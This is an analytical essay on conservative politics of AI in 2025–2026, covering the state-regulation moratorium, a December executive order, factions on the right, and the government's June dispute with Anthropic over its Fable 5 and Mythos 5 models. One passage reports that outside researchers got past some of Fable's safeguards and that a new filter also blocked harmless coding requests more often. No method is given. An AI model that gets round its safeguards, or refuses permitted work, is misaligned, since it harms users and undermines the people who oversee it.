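### The moratorium

A day after the Times released that interview, the factions had a specific policy to fight over. On 22 May, according to Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget with a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The provision covered nearly all laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", according to an opinion piece for Fox News. It would have cancelled dozens of existing laws and blocked new ones,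 though general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The Senate's version replaced the direct ban with restrictions on federal broadband funds for states that didn't comply.

Supporters of the proposal wanted to avoid fifty sets of rules and, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) explains, to give Congress time to write a national framework. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) attributes it to the tech right. Barthold's City Journal essay *Tech Progress in Weimar America* reports that Vance told the comedian Theo Von he liked the idea of stopping California from imposing "woke" rules, but also thought Tennessee should be able to protect its country musicians.

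Opponents of the moratorium on the right gave various reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and wouldn't meet again for two years. Tutor (2025) made a similar case in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, citing state laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors defended the powers of the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) criticized the party for returning to its old libertarian habits. On Bannon's show, the lawyer Mike Davis called the proposal an "AI amnesty".

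In the Senate, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz, who strongly supported the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage, and the compromise collapsed. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1.

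That count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Mark Beall, who works on AI safeguards at the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that everyone had realised by then that the proposal lacked the votes to pass. Its supporters had nothing to gain from voting for it. Still, the populists had beaten the technology industry on regulation, something Douthat had said in January they weren't managing to do.

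They also did it without settling how far AI will go. Some opponents, such as Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, had the distant future in mind. Allen considers the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one blasphemous. But the arguments that brought in governors and state legislators were about children, states' rights and products already in use. Douthat's claim that the outcome depends above all on AI's progress doesn't fit this episode very well, although his worries about companion chatbots do.

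### The December order

Despite the populists' recent victory in Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told his administration to sue states that try to regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, a critical account posted on Schneier on Security in March 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding. The threat to withhold money resembles the Senate's broadband plan, but Trump made it without the Senate.

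The order is good evidence for Douthat's judgment about who was stronger in the White House. The president gave the industry much of what it had asked for despite a 99–1 defeat and a survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI. Andreessen's side had also become more willing to fight. In August 2025 his firm joined Meta and others in pledging $200 million to political committees that, according to Woolf, would target politicians sceptical of AI.

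The order did not end the argument either. Benson and Atterbury (2026) reported in *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* that by June 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was calling the attempt to override the states "bad policy" and "even worse politics". Hawley described AI as perhaps his party's "defining choice" of the next half century.

Douthat said little about either the moratorium or the order. He and Vance did not mention the moratorium when they discussed AI, even though the House was about to pass it. Applying his January analysis to these events is therefore an inference, and he may interpret them differently.

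### An alliance that failed, or one that populists might wreck

John Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues that the synthesis has already failed, though he doesn't discuss Douthat. His main example is Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, who proposed an alliance between technology and the family in February 2025. She thought technology could make working from home easier and give every child a patient tutor. Ehrett sees little sign of this alliance a year later. He points to wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling, a new eugenics in Silicon Valley and the administration's repeated efforts to stop states from restraining AI.

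He believes the failure was inevitable because the two sides disagree about what a person is. In his account, conservatives think people are finite and need particular families, places and kinds of work, while AI's enthusiasts promise that anyone can become anything.

Ehrett thinks the alliance broke down in practice over what people who lose their jobs to AI will do instead. He describes a prominent investor who predicted that AI would create a flood of small businesses. Ehrett chased him into a hallway to ask what kind. The investor looked at a loss, then said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett writes that a single mother who loses her call-centre job needs work now.

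This is a serious challenge to Vance's argument about bank tellers and to Douthat, who had treated job losses as a later stage and put loneliness and childlessness first. But one investor's answer doesn't show what AI will do to employment. Calling the collapse "inevitable" is also too strong, since the tech side had the president's support and little need to compromise, which could explain the collapse without any clash of philosophies. Ehrett regrets the collapse, and his hope that technology might serve human-sized goals, such as curing cancer, is close to the Golden Path. He adds a reason to doubt that traditionalists can get there as junior partners.

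Technology optimists see the populists as the danger. Barthold considers them the shakier members of the coalition, and his list of clashes includes Douthat's question to Peter Thiel about building tools for the Antichrist. He wants to revive "fusionism", the political writer Frank Meyer's 1960s theory that libertarians and traditionalists should unite against a common enemy. Meyer had collectivist liberalism and Communism in mind, while Barthold means the progressive left. He warns populists that tearing down the technology industry would hurt the families they want to protect, who need cheaper energy, better medicine and affordable houses.

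Barthold concedes that a moratorium with no plan for federal rules "went too far", and says the industry must accept reasonable legal limits and prove that it's good for families. James Pethokoukis, another optimist, is less conciliatory and ridicules Hawley for treating AI as a plot by Silicon Valley elites against working people.

Hatred of the left may hold the coalition together on other subjects, but on AI some populists keep finding useful allies on the left. Left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey opposed the moratorium alongside Bannon, and Barthold himself mentions that Bannon posed for a picture with Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law for Biden.

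### Two sides or three camps

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in August 2026, divides the right into three camps. Its skeptics, who include Hawley and DeSantis, roughly match Douthat's populists, and its techno-optimists match his tech right. The third camp, which it adds to Douthat's two, is much larger and contains the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. They like business and dislike regulation, but many haven't thought much about AI. They usually side with the optimists and make easy concessions to voters, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity.

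Douthat's picture better explains what the argument is about. He never claimed it was complete, and he mentioned religious conservatives and the followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as further factions. But the third camp helps explain the votes, because legislators with strong convictions about AI don't usually behave as Congress did. A House majority passed a sweeping moratorium that at least one member hadn't noticed, and a few weeks later almost every senator voted to remove it.

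Some disputes don't fit either account of the split. Techno-optimists such as David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, want American companies to sell advanced chips to China, while many conservatives otherwise friendly to AI oppose the sales. Some skeptics and some optimists support public ownership stakes in AI companies. Cruz is also hard to place, because The American Conservative puts him in the middle while Woolf counts him among the tech right's friends. In a June 2026 column excerpted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), Douthat later noted a division within the technology world between libertarians in the administration and the effective altruists at Anthropic.

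The American Conservative agrees with Douthat that the optimists dominate the administration, though it thinks Sacks's departure left something of a vacuum and that Trump's views could change. It expects inertia to favour the optimists, who have more money and momentum, while the skeptics lack a clear positive programme. But sustained voter anger could move the middle camp towards the skeptics, especially if AI disrupts more lives over the next few years. This is probably the most concrete way the speed of AI could decide the argument between Andreessen and Bannon, because it would force many Republicans who have no firm opinion about AI to form one.

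## The dispute over Anthropic's Fable model and who controls AI

In June 2026 the Trump administration drove Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to take its newest models offline, after spending a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Douthat responded with a column about who will rule a world that depends on AI.

### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that a model called Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly and showed it only to the government and selected companies. On 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

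Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its customers, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

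Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed Fable doing. The comparison relies on Anthropic's tests of its own product, but outsiders couldn't examine the government's case at all. The government had not published the order when Just Security discussed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

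The two sides also seem to have talked before the letter arrived. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote on his site Hyperdimensional that officials had demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable and that the company had not, for reasons he couldn't establish. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Anthropic's two posts don't mention such a request. If officials did ask first, the order looks less capricious than in Anthropic's account.

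Anthropic and the government settled the dispute by negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let the government test its most capable models before releasing them broadly. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which the company had released three weeks earlier without such approval.

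### From factions to institutions

Douthat's column appeared in the Times on 16 June, while the two sides were still negotiating, and a newspaper in Oman reprinted it as *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026). He enjoyed the irony that a free-market White House had twice used heavy regulatory measures against the country's leading AI company, while Anthropic, which says it wants democratic oversight, had objected each time to the way the government exercised it.

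He acknowledged that the people involved distrust one another. The administration's technologists tend to be libertarians, while he described those running Anthropic as effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. But he thought the clash would have happened anyway, because there is "too much potential power here" for people not to fight over it.

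Douthat expects governments to look for a veto over AI companies that doesn't destroy their ability to innovate, while the companies try to keep control of their models and influence how governments use them. The possible outcomes range from nationalization in all but name to companies taking over the government in practice, or becoming so entangled with it that it can't let them fail. He also expects companies to turn on each other, since one that pulled far enough ahead could make its partners irrelevant. He mentioned Amazon here but said he wasn't accusing it of anything.

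In early 2025, Douthat judged the politics of AI by asking whether Andreessen's side or Bannon's had more influence with Trump. His new argument implies that a White House run by either man would eventually fight whichever company had the strongest model. Douthat can argue this without saying whether AGI is near, which he won't do, because AI only has to be powerful enough to be worth controlling, and officials evidently thought Fable was. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* similarly argues that even if Mythos wasn't powerful enough to justify the order, the next model or the one after that would be.

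The June order is mixed evidence for this. It applied only to Anthropic, although Anthropic said a competitor's model had the same abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that David Sacks had publicly called the company "woke" and "leftist". Ball told his followers he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain.

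However, Anthropic had spent two months warning the public that Mythos was dangerous. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The two sides also settled quickly, without either changing its politics. Bove points out that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public and would not have wanted investors to worry that the government might switch off its products.

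Hostility to Anthropic may well explain why the company was the first target. Douthat claims that other companies and presidents will have the same fight, but a single case can't establish that. The case does count against his earlier view that regulation follows disaster, since officials acted before any publicly known harm.

His joke about Anthropic is a little unfair. The company's June statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). An unpublished order that gives no detailed reasons is quite different from what Anthropic proposed. Axios observed that Washington had shown it could stop a model but had not settled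 who should decide, or on what evidence.

### The Pentagon and the courts

The first of the two regulatory weapons Douthat mentioned, a Pentagon order, concerned how the government could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to allow "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Kahn reports, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them for government contracts.

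This dispute fits Douthat's account better than the one over Fable, because the two sides were openly arguing about control. Anthropic was trying to limit how the government used its product, and the government refused to let a supplier set the limits.

The Pentagon wanted these terms from AI suppliers in general, so another company that asked for the same exceptions could have ended up in the same fight. This doesn't explain the penalty as well. The Pentagon could have just bought its AI elsewhere, but it also stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work, which looks more like punishment.

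Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court. Douthat's column describes presidents, executives and foreign powers contending for AI but omits courts, which can slow a takeover by either the government or a company when someone sues.

### The switch

Douthat thought the Fable order was also a warning to other countries. If their economies come to depend on models made and regulated in America, he wrote, "the US government will control the on-off switch". He cited "Europe 2031", a scenario in which the European Union lacks strong models of its own and must depend politically and economically on either the United States or China. He acknowledged that this might be too alarmist, because Europe has other technologies to bargain with and open-source models might stay competitive.

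Some foreigners seem to have drawn this lesson. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) said that France had announced its government would not use American-made AI for this reason. UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument* summarizes the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman's argument that the quarrels with Anthropic are leading some countries to consider building their own AI on Chinese open-source code. That would be an awkward result if, as Douthat presumed, the order was meant to keep a compromised Fable out of Chinese hands.

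The switch was also cruder than his metaphor suggests. In June, the government could not turn Fable off for foreigners alone, so Americans lost a popular product too. A ban on one country would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on every foreign national.

### Questions for the left, and then for the right

Douthat had already asked what ordinary voters should want from AI, but only about progressive voters. In his early 2026 column on the left's AI politics, he asked whether the left should protect human jobs or share out the wealth that AI creates.

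Protecting jobs might mean keeping people in work that a machine could do more cheaply, to preserve their dignity and bargaining power or to guard against a rogue AI. He warned that this could easily become a racket for unionized public employees, but could also imagine a better version that kept people in command of AI systems. The alternative was a public stake in AI companies' wealth, paid out as a universal income. Some billionaires seem almost eager for that arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI has funded a basic income experiment, and Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income".

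The choice is partly about power, because people who live on a dividend depend on somebody else's willingness to keep paying it and, unlike workers whose labour is needed, cannot go on strike. Douthat raised this when he asked what the bargain would mean for the power of elites over a much longer period.

He also asked whether the left should defend human exceptionalism. He argued that much left-wing thought has dismissed the soul and free will, or treated humanity as a cancer on the planet. People who believe such things may struggle to explain why a human should outrank an efficient machine. He wanted the left to believe that human selves are more than neural circuitry and that people should stay in charge.

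On the right, Douthat ended with "one question at a time" and doesn't appear to have returned to the subject. The same questions would split Trump's coalition badly. Bannon wants to protect workers, while Musk is already offering them an income instead. Religious conservatives can easily defend human exceptionalism, but members of the tech right who hope to merge with machines would struggle to do so.

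Douthat interviewed Vance again in June 2026, but AI didn't come up. In *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, they discussed the peace deal with Iran, Vance's religious memoir and his disagreements with the Pope. A year earlier, Vance had told Douthat he hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI. Pope Leo had since published an encyclical on the subject, which Douthat could have asked Vance about. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), published the same month as the interview, found it unclear how the vice president's ideas would become policy.

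Douthat wrote about the encyclical in *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, where he discussed the disappointment of sceptics such as Gregory Conti, a politics professor at Princeton, who wished the Pope had called for resistance to the age of AI instead of declaring that it had begun. But the question in his title is a matter of personal conscience, and a political programme needs a position on what the law should be.

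### Conservatives with a programme

Other conservatives have stated their demands more openly. Conti followed up in July with *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (2026). Pethokoukis (2026), who wrote "The Conservative Futurist" and disagrees completely with Conti, says the essay asks conservatives to oppose both current and future advances in AI. Geoffrey Miller, who posts on LessWrong as geoffreymiller, made a narrower case at the National Conservatism Conference for stopping the reckless development of AGI and superintelligence. He thinks AI safety campaigners have neglected potential allies on the right.

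Ball would regulate much less. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* reports that he opposes almost all AI regulation, but he and a former Biden adviser called for "appropriate guardrails" against catastrophic risks. Some of his old allies denounced him as a turncoat. Compact also describes a new AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The council's members are mostly social conservatives, and they decided to avoid debates about regulation. The magazine suggests that the members' arguments could justify a ban on superintelligence, as similar arguments supported an attempt to ban human cloning two decades ago.

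Compact sees a problem for people who want the government to leave business alone. They usually want this to keep power from becoming concentrated, but some people in the AI industry think they are building something that could govern the world. That prospect is close to the corporate takeover in Douthat's column, and it gives even libertarians a reason to want some restraint. Ball replied that he doesn't think a single world-ruling AI is likely.

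In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown through voluntary cooperation and regulation. Nicastro (2026) recounts in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Altman and Musk supported him, and that Bannon headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Bernie Sanders. Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration had handled Fable in much this way, with broad power to intervene and no settled rules for using it. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published later that month, Day (2026) warned readers of The American Conservative not to let polarization get in the way of careful thought.

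Kahn reports that, even before the Fable dispute, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to burden smaller competitors. The accusation is somewhat plausible for the mandatory testing and audits that Amodei requested in June, because they would cost a giant company proportionally less than a start-up. It is less plausible for a slowdown, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

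Douthat doesn't appear to have commented on Amodei's proposals or on Sacks's charge. In Douthat's terms, Amodei is offering the government the veto it wants in exchange for rules that a company can predict and may help to write.
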